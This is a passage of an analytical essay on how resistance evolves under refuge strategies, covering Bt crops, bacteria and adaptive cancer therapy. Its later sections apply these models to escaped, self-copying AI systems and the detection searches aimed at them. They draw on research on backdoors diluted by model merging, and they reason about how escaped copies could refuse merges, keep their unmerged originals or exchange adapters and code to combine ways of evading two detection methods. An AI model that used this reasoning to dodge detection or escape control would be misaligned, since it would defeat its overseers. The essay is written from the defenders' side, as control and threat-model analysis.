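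| Carrière and Tabashnik, pests with practical resistance | 0.14 | 0.76 | 84% | 7 | 29 |

Average fitness costs therefore delay resistance in a clone-forming pest by about two generations when the refuge is 10%. With a 50% refuge, they roughly double the delay, but they don't reverse resistance in any row of the table.

Even these estimates may be too high. Carrière and Tabashnik left the sugarcane borer out of the 30% figure because its resistant strains showed no cost, a result they attribute to inbreeding in the laboratory. With the borer included, the average cost is 21%, and the difference from pests with practical resistance is no longer close to statistical significance. Among closely related strains, which make the fairest comparison, the average cost was 12%, and 27 of 46 cases showed no cost. Huang (2020), in *Dominance and fitness costs of insect resistance*, used only experiments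 on maize and cotton plants and found no cost in 60% of cases. In the 15 single-gene cases, resistant insects were on average 1.10 times as fit as susceptible ones without the toxin. Carrière and Tabashnik suspect that results above 1 come from comparing resistant insects with an inbred susceptible strain, since mutations that break a gene rarely help their carrier.

The average fitness cost is also the wrong figure to use for clones, because if several resistant clones are present, the one with the lowest cost spreads fastest. The review *Resistance to Bt Maize by Western Corn Rootworm* describes two field strains of this beetle, Cresco and Hopkinton, that were both resistant to the same Bt maize. Resistance reduced survival and egg production in Cresco but had no detectable cost in Hopkinton. A refuge large enough to hold back a clone like Cresco would not stop one like Hopkinton.

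Growers could try to raise the fitness cost of resistance, which depends on what the insect eats. *Fitness costs associated with Vip3Aa resistance on various hosts in Helicoverpa zea* found that resistance to the Bt toxin Vip3Aa reduced the corn earworm's survival to adulthood by 18.4% on an artificial diet, 25.4% on cotton leaves and 36.9% on ordinary maize. If the toxin did resistant insects no harm, the refuges needed to stop resistance spreading in a clone would be about 84%, 80% and 73%, respectively. Crowder and Carrière also suggest using natural enemies that kill resistant insects more readily, and toxins to which resistance makes insects more vulnerable. They leave open whether any of this would be practical.

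*Refuge strategies for managing pest resistance in transgenic agriculture* (2002) found, using an economic model, that keeping refuges in the long run is optimal for society only if the fitness cost of resistance exceeds the discount rate, the rate at which people value future benefits less than present ones. This is probably because, when the fitness cost is too low, giving up land now does too little to restore susceptibility later.

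### Treating lightly

A high dose achieves much less against clones than against moths, and a lower dose makes the inequality easier to satisfy. If a share s of susceptible individuals survives the treatment, the condition becomes

cP > (w − s)(1 − P).

At the averages of 0.23 and 0.63, a dose that spares half of the susceptible individuals lowers the required refuge from 73% to 36%. Growers would get weaker pest control, because the toxin would kill only about a third of the susceptible pests across the landscape.

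Survivors can also hold back resistant individuals by competing with them. Most models of Bt resistance leave this out. Hackett and Bonsall (2016) point out in *Type of fitness cost influences the rate of evolution of resistance* that these models usually treat the cost of resistance as a fixed reduction in survival, unaffected by competition.

In the simplest model of crowding, bacteria or tumour cells multiply until they reach a density K, at which food or space runs out. Resistant cells growing alone at density R multiply at a rate r(1 − R/K), where r is their rate without crowding. If treatment instead holds the total population, susceptible and resistant, at a higher density B, the resistant cells multiply at r(1 − B/K). When R is 1% of K and B is 80% of K, their growth rate is about a fifth of what it would be if they grew alone. Aggressive treatment removes the susceptible cells, so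 the resistant cells multiply faster, an effect ecologists call competitive release.

Competitive suppression works even when resistant and susceptible cells are equally fit, because they still compete for the same food. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017) calculated in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* that holding a population at the highest tolerable level, which they call containment, can more than double the time until treatment fails, even when the cells are equally fit. But containment only slows resistant cells. If the two types are equally fit, crowding slows susceptible cells just as much, and every dose of the drug raises the resistant share. That share falls only if resistant cells multiply more slowly than susceptible ones, or suffer more from crowding, when the drug is absent.

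### Containing resistant bacteria

Hansen, Karslake and colleagues (2020), in *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria*, tested competitive suppression in vials of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They put the same small number of doxycycline-resistant bacteria into two vials and added susceptible bacteria to one of them, so that nine tenths of its cells were susceptible. A computer monitored this mixed vial and added doxycycline whenever its density rose above a set limit, up to a maximum concentration. Both vials received the same doses, so any difference between them came from the susceptible cells.

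The vials with only resistant bacteria exceeded the limit after 6 to 9 hours. All but one of the mixed vials stayed below it for the whole experiment, more than 18 hours. When Hansen and colleagues halved the limit and started with fewer susceptible bacteria, both kinds of vial exceeded it at about the same time. The higher limit was between half and two thirds of the density the bacteria could reach on their own, and the lower one was between a quarter and a third. Susceptible cells therefore helped only when they were numerous enough to use up a substantial share of the food.

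By the end, most of the bacteria in the mixed vials were resistant. The susceptible cells had delayed the resistant strain's rise but not reversed it, even though the resistant strain grew about 10% more slowly than they did without the drug. Suppression was also easier in the vials than it might be elsewhere, because a constant flow of fresh medium washed out about 0.4% of the cells each minute. Crowding only had to slow growth to near that rate to stop the population from rising. Hansen and colleagues stress that their results come from the laboratory and that for some infections, such as bacterial meningitis, no level of bacteria is acceptable.

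### Adaptive therapy for cancer

Robert Gatenby and colleagues at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida applied the same reasoning to incurable cancers. Doctors usually give patients with these cancers the highest dose they can tolerate until the tumour grows again. Adaptive therapy instead stops treatment while many susceptible cells are still alive and resumes it when the tumour has regrown. The breaks give susceptible cells a refuge in time instead of space. If resistant cells multiply more slowly than susceptible ones without the drug, their share falls during each break. Treatment can keep working as long as the breaks undo what resistant cells gain under the drug.

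Moffitt started the first trial in 2015, in men with advanced prostate cancer that kept growing after treatment to lower testosterone. The drug, abiraterone, blocks an enzyme that the body and some tumour cells use to make testosterone. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, designed the schedule with a model of three competing cell types: cells that need testosterone from elsewhere, cells that make their own, and cells that don't need it. Doctors tracked the tumour through PSA, a protein that prostate cells release into the blood. Each man took abiraterone until his PSA had fallen by more than half, stopped until it returned to its starting level, then started again.

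In *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) compared 17 men on this schedule with 16 who took the drug continuously.

| Result | Adaptive therapy (17 men) | Continuous treatment (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until scans showed progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
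| Still in treatment cycles without progression | 4 men, after 53 to 70 months | none |

The men on adaptive therapy spent 46% of their time in the trial without abiraterone. The differences between the groups are large, but the researchers did not assign men to them at random. The comparison group came from the hospital's records of men who had qualified for the trial but chosen standard treatment. The trial also counted progression only while a man was taking the drug. A man whose cancer grew during a break could restart treatment and stay in the trial, which would lengthen the adaptive group's time to progression. This rule cannot explain the difference in survival, but differences between the men who joined the trial and those who declined might. Mistry criticised how the team had analysed and reported the first results, and the team defended its work in Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues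 (2021), *Response to Mistry*.

The evidence that resistant cells declined during the breaks is indirect, because nobody counted them. In the 2022 paper, researchers fitted a model to each man's PSA readings and estimated that susceptible cells suppressed resistant ones two to three times more strongly, relative to the reverse effect, than the team had assumed before the trial. In simulations of the four men who were still in cycles, the resistant population shrank. The team inferred that resistance had a cost because susceptible cells were the majority before treatment. But resistant cells could also have been rare because they had arisen recently, even if they grew just as fast. A 2025 review, *Adaptive cancer therapy*, describes the energy cost of resistance as the hypothetical basis of the competition.

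Treatment breaks alone do not seem enough. In earlier trials, men with prostate cancer received hormone treatment continuously or with breaks, and *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* reports little or no difference in how the cancer progressed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to eight months of continuous treatment before the first break, and to a rule that allowed breaks only once PSA had fallen very low. In their simulations, almost no susceptible cells were left to compete by then. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, but it agrees with what Hansen and colleagues later saw in the low-density vials.

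More recent work has started to test the fitness cost of resistance directly. *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer* (2025) reported that mice with ovarian cancer lived longer when researchers adjusted the dose of carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug, to the tumour's response, even though the average daily dose was no higher. Resistant cells were less fit without the drug, both in culture and in mice. According to the Institute of Cancer Research, when the two cell types were mixed, susceptible cells outcompeted the resistant ones, which did not survive.

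Randomised trials in patients have not yet settled the question. ACTOv, a British trial of adaptive carboplatin for ovarian cancer, aims to enrol 80 women, and Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at adaptive therapy with carboplatin chemotherapy* gives 30 November 2026 as the end of recruitment. A prostate cancer trial in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands compares the Moffitt schedule with continuous treatment, using abiraterone or a similar drug. Icon Cancer Centre's *ANZadapt* gives its planned size as 168 people. In August 2026 the trial was in follow-up, and the *ANZadapt* page of ANZUP, the group leading it, listed no results.

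### When sparing susceptible individuals backfires

If resistance has no fitness cost, crowding can still delay a resistant clone, but only if susceptible and resistant individuals draw on the same limited supply. In an ordinary refuge they often don't. Susceptible aphids on unprotected plants do not use up the sap in a protected field next door, and the toxin kills any that move there, so the resistant aphids have that field to themselves. In a tumour or a vial of bacteria, susceptible and resistant cells live side by side, so leaving some susceptible cells alive slows the growth of the resistant ones. Farmers who wanted the same effect would have to let susceptible pests live on the crop itself and accept the damage.

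Surviving susceptible cells can also become resistant. Hansen, Woods and Read weighed this against the benefit of crowding. Suppose that a share m of the offspring of susceptible cells mutate to resistance. If treatment holds the total at B, there are B − R susceptible cells, and they add m × r(B − R)(1 − B/K) resistant cells per unit of time. Their crowding meanwhile prevents the growth of rR(B − R)/K resistant cells. The benefit is larger when

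R > m(K − B).

For example, if a tumour could reach ten billion cells, treatment holds it at five billion, and one new cell in a million becomes resistant, the threshold is 5,000 resistant cells. If the tumour starts with more than that, containment delays failure longer than aggressive treatment. If it starts with fewer, containment speeds up resistance at first, and it delays failure longer only if the slower growth later makes up for the lost time. If the tolerable population B is below the threshold, aggressive treatment is always better.

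This calculation contradicts the common assumption that a cost always favours containment. A cost that makes resistant cells multiply more slowly raises the threshold, because slowly growing cells lose less to crowding; a cost of 0.5 doubles it. If resistance instead makes cells more sensitive to crowding, the threshold falls. Hansen and colleagues could not produce the harmful case in their vials, where mutations were too rare to matter. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, which adds to the danger of leaving many alive.

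Letting a tumour regrow carries further risks for the patient, including severe symptoms, new metastases and more mutations (Soboleva, Grossmann and colleagues, 2025, *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic*). Doctors also need to know how the tumour is responding in order to time the breaks in treatment. PSA is a convenient measure for prostate cancer, but it reflects the total number of cancer cells, not how many are resistant. For many other cancers doctors depend on scans, which they usually repeat only about every three months.

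## The case that mixing could be engineered among AI systems

A copied AI model has only one parent unless someone merges it with another model, which developers now do routinely. Defenders might make a refuge work through merging if an unwanted trait weakened when its carrier merged with a susceptible system, and if carriers kept merging. Mating has this effect in moths, where resistance weakens in the offspring of resistant and susceptible parents. Nobody seems to have tested the idea on escaped AI systems, so it is an inference from merging experiments and insect models.

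### How AI systems exchange inherited material

A model's weights are a long list of numbers. Two models that started from the same base model have lists of the same length and order, so a program can average them position by position to produce a third. The biologist Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, describes this merging as mainstream practice, with standard tools and thousands of merged models. Hugging Face, an online repository, held more than three million models by 2026, and most models in such repositories descend from a few base models. Gilestro treats merging as the equivalent of sexual reproduction, and retraining a model on one parent's output as the equivalent of asexual reproduction.

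Developers also exchange adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for one task while the base model stays unchanged. Other models built on the same base can load them. Routing keeps several specialised models intact and sends each question to the one trained for it. AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, can pass each other instructions, code and saved notes. Adapters, code and instructions are passed on whole, whereas averaging passes on only a fraction of each parent's changes.

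Evolutionary biologists have compared this traffic to horizontal transfer, in which bacteria pass genes to cells that are not their offspring. *Horizontal Transfer, Coevolution and the Emergence of Multi-Drug Resistance*, by Jordt, Top and Kerr, describes how plasmids, pieces of DNA separate from the bacterial chromosome, often carry genes for antibiotic resistance and can spread this way. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose in *Evolvable AI* (April 2026) that regulators should "treat model variants as genetic material". They expect AI systems that evolve by natural selection to appear soon. Maarten Boudry calls this estimate overstated, and they defend it in *Reply to Boudry* (2026).

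According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the three researchers list adapters and model merges among the ways AI systems could keep and recombine useful changes. The comparison with bacteria applies mainly to code. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that a language model could work out what it needs to survive and copy itself, then find and incorporate code that meets those needs. Bacteria similarly acquire resistance that unrelated lineages have already evolved, without needing the right mutation to arise in their own lineage.

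### Is an unwanted trait recessive in a merged model?

A refuge delays resistance in moths because RS insects die like SS ones. The nearest equivalent of an RS insect is a model that developers merge from one carrier of an unwanted trait and one clean model. Its dominance can be measured on the same scale as an insect's:

h = (merged − clean) / (carrier − clean),

where each term is how often a model shows the trait. An h of 0 means that the merged model behaves like its clean parent, and an h of 1 that it behaves like the carrier.

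The closest experiments concern backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to classify sentences as positive or negative. They made one clean version and five versions that each carried a different backdoor. They averaged each backdoored version with the clean one, then averaged all six. The table gives the share of triggered sentences on which each model gave the attacker's answer, and h calculated from those shares. Clean models score above zero because they sometimes give that answer by mistake.

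| Backdoor | Carrier alone | Clean model | Carrier + clean | h | All six merged | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0% | 8.6% | 59.3% | 0.55 | 12.7% | 0.04 |
| InsertSent | 100.0% | 3.8% | 34.7% | 0.32 | 3.9% | 0.00 |
| Syntactic | 95.7% | 16.8% | 38.5% | 0.28 | 19.2% | 0.03 |
| LWS | 97.9% | 21.5% | 66.1% | 0.58 | 32.0% | 0.14 |
| BITE | 81.5% | 41.4% | 58.0% | 0.41 | 47.5% | 0.15 |

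Merging with one clean model leaves the backdoor about halfway between dominant and recessive, with an average h of 0.43, far above the 0.05 that Andow allows for a high dose. In the six-model merge, where five partners lack any given backdoor, the average falls to 0.07. On three other datasets, the six-model merge gave an average h between about 0.01 and 0.15. The number of partners therefore determines how dominant the backdoor is, as the dose of toxin does for resistance in insects. Merging did not reduce accuracy on ordinary sentences.

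Averaging the five backdoored models without the clean one worked nearly as well as averaging all six, because no two of the five shared a backdoor. If this carried over to resistance, merging lineages would weaken the methods of evading detection that differed between them, but preserve any method they all shared.

Later work also found that the number of merged models matters, but that one trait was harder to remove. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports an unwanted behaviour that appeared in 91.67% of tests when researchers merged two models and in none when they merged seven. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) found that adding a clean model trained on the same task partly reduced a backdoor in a merge of image classifiers.

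Gilestro explains the dilution with an old theory of heredity. Before biologists accepted Mendel's work, many believed that offspring blended their parents' traits. Fleeming Jenkin objected in 1867 that blending would halve a rare favourable variant at every cross until it vanished. Weight averaging works similarly, because a change that only one of N parents carries has 1/N of its original strength in the merged model. The backdoors' effects faded faster than their strength, with an average of 43% of the effect remaining at half strength and only 7% at one sixth, so a trait may need a minimum strength to show at all.

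In Gilestro's experiments, averaging preserved skills that the base model could learn easily and weakened difficult ones. On easy tasks, an average of specialised models with 7 billion weights each still scored 100% on two of three task types. On hard tasks, the average scored 0.41, no better than the best single specialist, while routing questions to specialists scored 0.50. This suggests that an easily learned way of evading detection would be closer to dominant. Routing would make any trait dominant on the questions sent to its carrier, because the carrier stays intact.

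Averaging also weakens traits that defenders want to keep. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended two models trained to follow instructions with their base models. Their scores on a toxicity test worsened to near the base models' level, although their scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed. *AlignMerge* (2025) found that plain merging with a safety-tuned model often combined "the worst of both worlds", producing models that gave technical hints in reply to harmful requests and did worse on ordinary tasks. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes merging as a way to improve a model's safety that takes little compute, but warns that a merged model's safety may vary with its capabilities. If late training is also what makes a copy detectable, merging could remove susceptibility as easily as resistance.

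### What compulsory merging would do

In the earlier example of 100,000 copies and a 10% refuge, 100 resistant and 9,990 susceptible copies survived the first search. Copying alone then made about 990 of the next 100,000 copies resistant.

Now suppose that every survivor must merge with another chosen at random, that the merged model replaces both, and that it can evade only if both could. A resistant copy then has about one chance in a hundred of merging with another resistant copy. Only about 10 of the next 100,000 copies are resistant, and one more round probably leaves none.

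In general, random merging in pairs turns the resistant share of the survivors, s = f / [f + (1 − f)P], into s² in the next generation. Resistance shrinks when s² is less than f, which simplifies to

f < [P/(1 − P)]².

With a 10% refuge the limit is about 1.2% of the population, and with a 30% refuge it is about 18%. Below the limit, resistance dies out even if it does not reduce its carriers' fitness. The refuge is more effective here than it is for moths, where it can only slow the spread of an R allele that does not reduce fitness. An R allele remains intact in RS offspring and can end up in an RR insect generations later. But averaging weakens a change to a half, a quarter and then an eighth of its strength, and the change does not recover by itself.

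The backdoor results suggest that merging would not remove real traits so completely. If h is treated as the chance that a merged copy evades a search, a copy merged from one carrier and one clean model has a 49% chance of surviving (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.43), compared with 10% for a susceptible copy. With five partners that lack the trait, the chance falls to 17%. One merge would therefore leave the carrier's descendants with an advantage, and defenders would need many partners or repeated merging to remove it. Backdoors are an imperfect stand-in for such traits, because attackers plant them deliberately and nothing selects for them between merges.

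### Releasing insects that must mate with the pest

Entomologists have proposed releasing susceptible mates to supplement the refuge. Their method developed from releasing sterile insects, which Arizona also used against a cotton pest. Alphey, Bonsall and Alphey (2009), in *Combining Pest Control and Resistance Management*, modelled the mass release of insects that are susceptible to the Bt toxin and carry a gene that kills only females. Breeders can switch the gene off while raising the insects.

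In *Combining refuges with transgenic insect releases*, Brewer and Bonsall describe releasing males that carry two S alleles and two copies of a lethal gene. When a released male mates with a wild female, all their daughters die early in development, which shrinks the pest population. Their sons survive and carry an S allele from their father, even if their mother was RR. One copy of the lethal gene is enough to kill a daughter, so the method does not depend on recessive resistance. The gene disappears once the releases stop, because it kills the daughters that inherit it.

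The 2009 models suggested that such releases could delay or reverse resistance and allow smaller refuges, including when the toxin does not reach a high dose. Alphey and her co-authors found thresholds in several variables, so they advised leaving a margin of error when choosing release numbers and refuge sizes. Brewer and Bonsall report that cage experiments with single populations have supported the idea.

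Their own model covered a harder case, in which resistance was well short of recessive. They simulated 121 fields, each able to hold about 10,000 insects, with survival rates taken from the diamondback moth, a pest of cabbages and related crops. On the Bt crop, 82% of RR insects and 20.5% of RS insects survived, so RS insects survived a quarter as often. The simulated farmers released up to ten engineered males for every wild male, either in every field or only in fields where pest numbers had passed a threshold.

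Releases in every field reliably eradicated the pest. Targeted releases eradicated it when the threshold was low and the release ratio high, and otherwise kept its numbers down. They also made resistance much more likely to die out. Where resistance persisted, they stopped it from becoming universal but did not greatly delay or reverse it.

The method needs every female to mate in order to reproduce, to mate only once, and to accept an engineered male as readily as a wild one. The model assumes all three. With ten engineered males per wild male, ten of every eleven females lose all their daughters. In the model a female could otherwise leave ten daughters, so the average falls to at most about 0.9 per female, even before the crop or crowding kills any, and the population shrinks. If females could recognise and avoid engineered males, the releases would fail.

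By inference, the software equivalent would be for defenders to release many detectable models for escaped copies to merge with. The nearest equivalent of the lethal gene is a merge that ruins the resulting model. Gilestro found that merging fails when two models have learned to answer the same kind of question in contradictory ways. In small image classifiers, raising the share of contradictory labels cut the merged model's accuracy from 0.97 to 0.03. Training models for longer on different tasks caused no such damage. Gilestro compares two contradictory habits to two alleles at the same place in the genome, and notes that a model, like a single chromosome, can carry only one of them.

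That comparison suggests merging could disrupt some kinds of resistance more than others. If a copy evades detection by responding differently to a test, its response conflicts with a susceptible model's, and the merged copy must lose at least one of the two. If it evades detection through an additional skill that doesn't conflict with anything, merging may preserve the skill. This is also an inference, since Gilestro did not study evasion.

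### Why a lineage need not take part

A female moth must mate to leave descendants, but an AI copy can leave thousands without merging, so defenders would have to enforce merging. Suppose that a share d of the resistant survivors copy themselves without merging. While resistance is rare, each round multiplies the resistant share of the population by about d/P, where P is the refuge share. Resistance declines only if d is smaller than P, so with a 10% refuge more than 90% of resistant copies must merge in every round. If half of the 100 resistant copies in the earlier example didn't merge, about 500 of the next 100,000 copies would be resistant, a fivefold rise.

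The limit resembles the one in nine above which RR moths that mate with one another can sustain their own growth. A search would also favour copies that decline to merge, because resistant copies that merge leave more descendants for defenders to catch. More generally, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller and his co-authors warn in their paper that any imperfect attempt to control the reproduction of AI systems will select most strongly for traits that allow escape.

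The calculation also leaves out that a computer can keep the original file after producing a merged one, whereas an RR moth can continue her line only through offspring that each have a second parent. If the merged copy turns out to be detectable, the original still evades the search and can copy itself again. Defenders would have to ensure that every merged model replaced its parents, which again requires control over the machines running the copies.

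In Gilestro's experiment on repeated merging, three lineages of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model each learned one new skill per generation for six generations. In one version, every lineage had to merge with another in each generation. In a second, merging was optional, and the program kept either the merged model or its unmerged parent, whichever scored better. In a third, the lineages never merged.

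| Rule | Final accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Merge every generation | 0.27 | Collapsed after three generations, from 0.65 |
| Merge only if the result scores better | 0.79 | Declined 44% of merges at first, all of them by the sixth generation |
| Never merge | 0.80 | No collapse |

Optional merging gave an early lead (0.68 compared with 0.60) that later disappeared. Once merging stopped improving the models, the selection rule removed it altogether. Even the initial refusal rate of 44% is more than four times the limit for a 10% refuge. The rule selected for accuracy on ordinary tasks, not for evading detection, and the population had only three lineages. But the result suggests that a lineage that keeps whichever version performs best may stop merging even without any pressure from defenders.

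Lineages may also do better when they merge with relatives. In Gilestro's experiment, lineages reached 0.66 when each merged with its own ancestor from three generations earlier, compared with 0.27 when they merged with contemporaries. The ancestor had learned nothing that contradicted its descendant. This suggests that escaped copies that merged only with compatible partners would often merge with their own kin. If the ancestor could already evade detection, merging with it would preserve that ability, just as mating between RR moths preserves resistance.

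Some AI systems could go further and influence the search for changes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes selection among existing variants from two processes that have no close parallel in moths. A system can pass on improvements it has learned, and an agent can decide where to direct the search for new ones. Such an agent could test a merge before adopting it and reject any that made it easier to detect.

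### When exchange spreads resistance

Mixing could spread resistance faster, because a lineage that can refuse changes that weaken it can also accept changes that protect it. Suppose resistance comes as an adapter or a piece of code, and each resistant copy passes it whole to one susceptible copy between searches. While resistance is rare, the ratio of resistant to susceptible copies then grows by about 2/P per round instead of 1/P. Starting from one resistant copy in a million, resistance reaches half the population in 5 rounds instead of 6 with a 10% refuge, and in 10 instead of 20 with a 50% refuge.

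Such exchange could also outweigh the fitness cost that lets a large refuge reverse resistance in clones. Even if defenders searched no machines, the ratio of resistant to susceptible copies would change by a factor of 2(1 − c) per round. Resistance would therefore spread at any fitness cost below 0.5, and no refuge, however large, could reverse it. These figures assume one transfer per copy per round, but transfer at any rate would favor resistance.

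Exchange can also combine partial forms of resistance. Geneticists call it the Fisher–Muller effect when recombination brings together useful changes from different lineages. Gilestro reproduced this effect by merging three models, each trained on a different type of task. The merged model scored 0.65 on average, compared with 0.59 for the best of the three, and was the only one competent at all three types of task.

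Mixing between lineages threatens the protection that defenders get from using two independent detection methods. If one lineage can evade the first method and another can evade the second, copying alone will never combine the two abilities, but a single exchange of adapters or code could.

Plant diseases can test how much such combining matters. Breeders give crops genes that stop particular pathogens, and a pathogen that overcomes two such genes is called a superpathogen. Fungi and other pathogens may reproduce clonally, sexually or in both ways. Zaffaroni, Rimbaud and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of pathogen reproduction system on the evolutionary and epidemiological control*, added sexual reproduction to a model of disease spreading across farmland. They compared four ways of using two resistance genes: combining both in one variety, mixing two varieties in a field, planting them in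 different fields, and alternating them over time.

Sex made a superpathogen more likely to establish itself when farmers mixed varieties or planted them in separate fields, provided that pathogens able to overcome one gene were already common. That condition matters because mating produces more superpathogens than mutation does only when these single types are common enough. For example, in a pathogen with one copy of each gene, 1% of individuals might be able to overcome the first crop gene and another 1% the second. If mating is random and the two traits are inherited independently, pairings between the two types produce about 50 superpathogens, which can overcome both genes, per million offspring. Mutation at a rate of one in a million would produce only about 0.02 per million offspring. If each type were one in a million, mutation would produce four times as many superpathogens as mating.

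When two resistance genes are planted in different varieties, whether mixed together or in separate fields, types that can overcome only one gene can become common because each can thrive on half of the crop. Putting both genes in every plant stops these types everywhere. By inference, defenders of computer networks should use both detection methods on every machine they search. If they used one method on some machines and the other elsewhere, copies that could evade only one method could multiply until they were able to exchange their resistance.

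The finding only partly supports the objection to engineered mixing. Sex did not materially change which strategy was best across the wide range of conditions that Zaffaroni and colleagues examined. There is also little other work to compare with theirs. They note that only three of 69 earlier models covered by a review included recombination, and that none of the studies they found compared purely clonal with mixed reproduction under otherwise equal conditions.

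In the models of Helps and colleagues, by contrast, mating usually made full-dose mixtures of two insecticides last longer. The two results are compatible because recombination creates double resistance when partly resistant individuals are common, and breaks it up when they are rare and most potential mates are susceptible. Exchanging software modules lacks the second effect, because a copy can gain one ability without giving up another, so it is worse for defenders than mating among pests is for farmers.

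Müller and his co-authors would restrict such exchange. According to The Brighter Side of News, they want humans to approve any step an AI system takes to deploy or host itself, and to review the origin of adapters and merged models before other systems inherit from them. A programme that encouraged escaped copies to merge would have to allow the unreviewed exchange that these controls are meant to prevent.

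## Whether mating is what makes refuges work in the field

If defenders cannot make AI copies merge, a refuge can slow resistance only by relaxing selection, that is, by keeping some susceptible copies away from the countermeasure. This claim about AI is an inference, and how much protection such a refuge would give depends on how refuges work in insects. The usual explanation is that they work through matings that put R alleles into RS insects, an effect often called dilution. Andow and the ecologist Anthony Ives have argued that this explanation is incomplete, and Andow ranks cross-field mating last among the ways a refuge works.

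### What happens when insects stay near home

*Evolution of resistance to Bt crops* (Ives and Andow, 2002) models European corn borers in a landscape of Bt fields and refuge fields. Before mating, some males leave the field where they grew up. Females mate in their home field, and some then fly elsewhere to lay eggs. In this model, male movement changes only who mates with whom, and female movement changes only how many eggs are laid on the Bt crop.

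In a model of how fast a rare R allele spreads, three things change when insects stay near home instead of mixing completely. Refuge females that stay put lay fewer eggs on the crop, so the toxin kills a smaller share of the susceptible insects and selection for resistance weakens. Insects that mate within their own field produce more RR young than random mating would, which speeds up resistance. Males carrying R are concentrated in Bt fields, where few females grow up and many susceptible males fly in from the refuge, so they mate less often and resistance slows.

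In the simulations, resistance took up to about 100 times as long to develop when insects stayed near home, while pest density less than doubled. Like-with-like mating raised the number of RR insects, but the other two effects outweighed it. This result contradicts the common advice to encourage as much movement between refuge and crop as possible.

Ives, Glaum and colleagues (2011), in *The evolution of resistance to two-toxin pyramid transgenic crops*, simulated a grid of 2,500 fields planted with a crop that makes two toxins. They concluded that non-random mating is "often the least important" of the three effects, though it is the most cited explanation for why refuges work. Short flights sometimes slowed resistance, but they sped it up when farmers moved the refuges every generation, because females were stranded among Bt fields and patches with many R alleles formed. With a 10% refuge,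 an R allele then rose from 0.1% to 1% in 36 generations, compared with 89 when insects flew far.

### What the ranking means for pests that never mate

Ives and his co-authors compared insects that mate at random with insects that mate partly at random. They did not compare mating with its absence. For complete mixing and a high dose, Ives and Andow derived a formula that, in the notation used here, reads

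Δq ≈ b(1 − P) × q(q + h),

where b is the number of young per adult that would survive if there were no crowding, and h is the share of RS insects that survive on the crop. If resistance is recessive, h is zero and the bracket contains only q, the chance that an R allele's partner is also R. Random mating supplies that factor of q. In a clone of RR aphids the partner is always R, so the factor disappears.

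The ranking therefore means that it matters little whether a moth's mate comes from her own field or the next one. Ives and Andow measured their corrections from a baseline that already includes the effect of mating.

The formula also weakens the case for relaxed selection, because b replaces the 1/P of the earlier calculation. In a refuge that sustains the pest, many susceptible larvae die of crowding, while the few resistant larvae on the crop have plenty of food. If b is 50, a value Ives and Andow used in their simulations, and q starts at 0.001, a 10% refuge delays resistance for about 22 generations instead of 111, and a 50% refuge for about 40 instead of 1,000. By the same reasoning, the ratio of resistant to susceptible clones would grow 46-fold per generation with a 10% refuge instead of tenfold, and resistant clones starting at one in a million would take over in about four generations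 instead of six. The clone figures are an inference, since the model covers only mating insects.

The earlier estimate that spraying a 20% refuge cuts the delay from 250 generations to 50 left out crowding, which changes the result. In Ives and Andow's model, sprays kill many larvae that would otherwise have died of crowding, and the share of susceptible insects that move onto the crop stays the same. In 4,000 simulations where insecticide killed 90% of the refuge larvae, resistance usually arrived no more than one or two generations sooner if a purely susceptible population could still persist. Where it could not, resistance often came much faster.

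Ives and colleagues also tested why resistance evolves more slowly to two toxins than to one. An insect needs resistance to both toxins to survive fully on a two-toxin crop, so fully resistant insects are much rarer at the start. To see whether that rarity explained the delay, they simulated a single toxin with an R allele a thousand times rarer than usual, which made RR insects as rare as doubly resistant ones. This delayed resistance only slightly. When they instead made RS insects die as often as insects with a single R allele do on the two-toxin crop, the single toxin lasted even longer than the pair. Most of the benefit of a second toxin therefore came from killing heterozygotes.

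Using two independent detection methods against AI copies, as has been proposed, would still benefit from the rarity of copies that resist both. But the larger benefit in Ives and colleagues' model requires heterozygotes, which copies do not have. This suggests that a second method would delay resistance less in AI copies than a second toxin does in moths.

### Departures too small to detect

Campagne, Smouse and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of violated high-dose refuge assumptions on evolution of Bt resistance*, asked how much less effective a refuge becomes when mating is slightly non-random or resistance is slightly less than fully recessive. They measured non-random mating with F, which is 0 when insects mate at random and 1 when every insect is a homozygote. If q is the frequency of the R allele, the share of RR insects is q² + Fq(1 − q). When F is 0.025, about one R allele in forty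 is in an RR insect, however rare R is.

They found that the two departures have almost the same effect and that their effects are nearly additive. R grows by roughly q(q + ε)(1 − P)/P per generation, where ε = F + h − Fh. Once ε is larger than q, ε determines how fast R grows. The table shows how long R takes to rise from 0.01% to 10% with a 20% refuge. Campagne and colleagues published the first and third results, and the other two come from their equations.

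| Departure from the assumptions | Generations |
|---|---|
| None (F = 0, h = 0) | 2,500 |
| Slightly non-random mating (F = 0.025, h = 0) | about 55 |
| Both slightly violated (F = 0.025, h = 0.025) | about 30 |
| No RS insects at all (F = 1, h = 0) | 5 |

The last row is equivalent to the clone formula. When F is 1, the ratio of R to S alleles grows by a factor of 1/P every generation, as it does in aphids. F therefore measures how close a mating pest is to behaving like a clone, and a small increase in F removes most of the delay.

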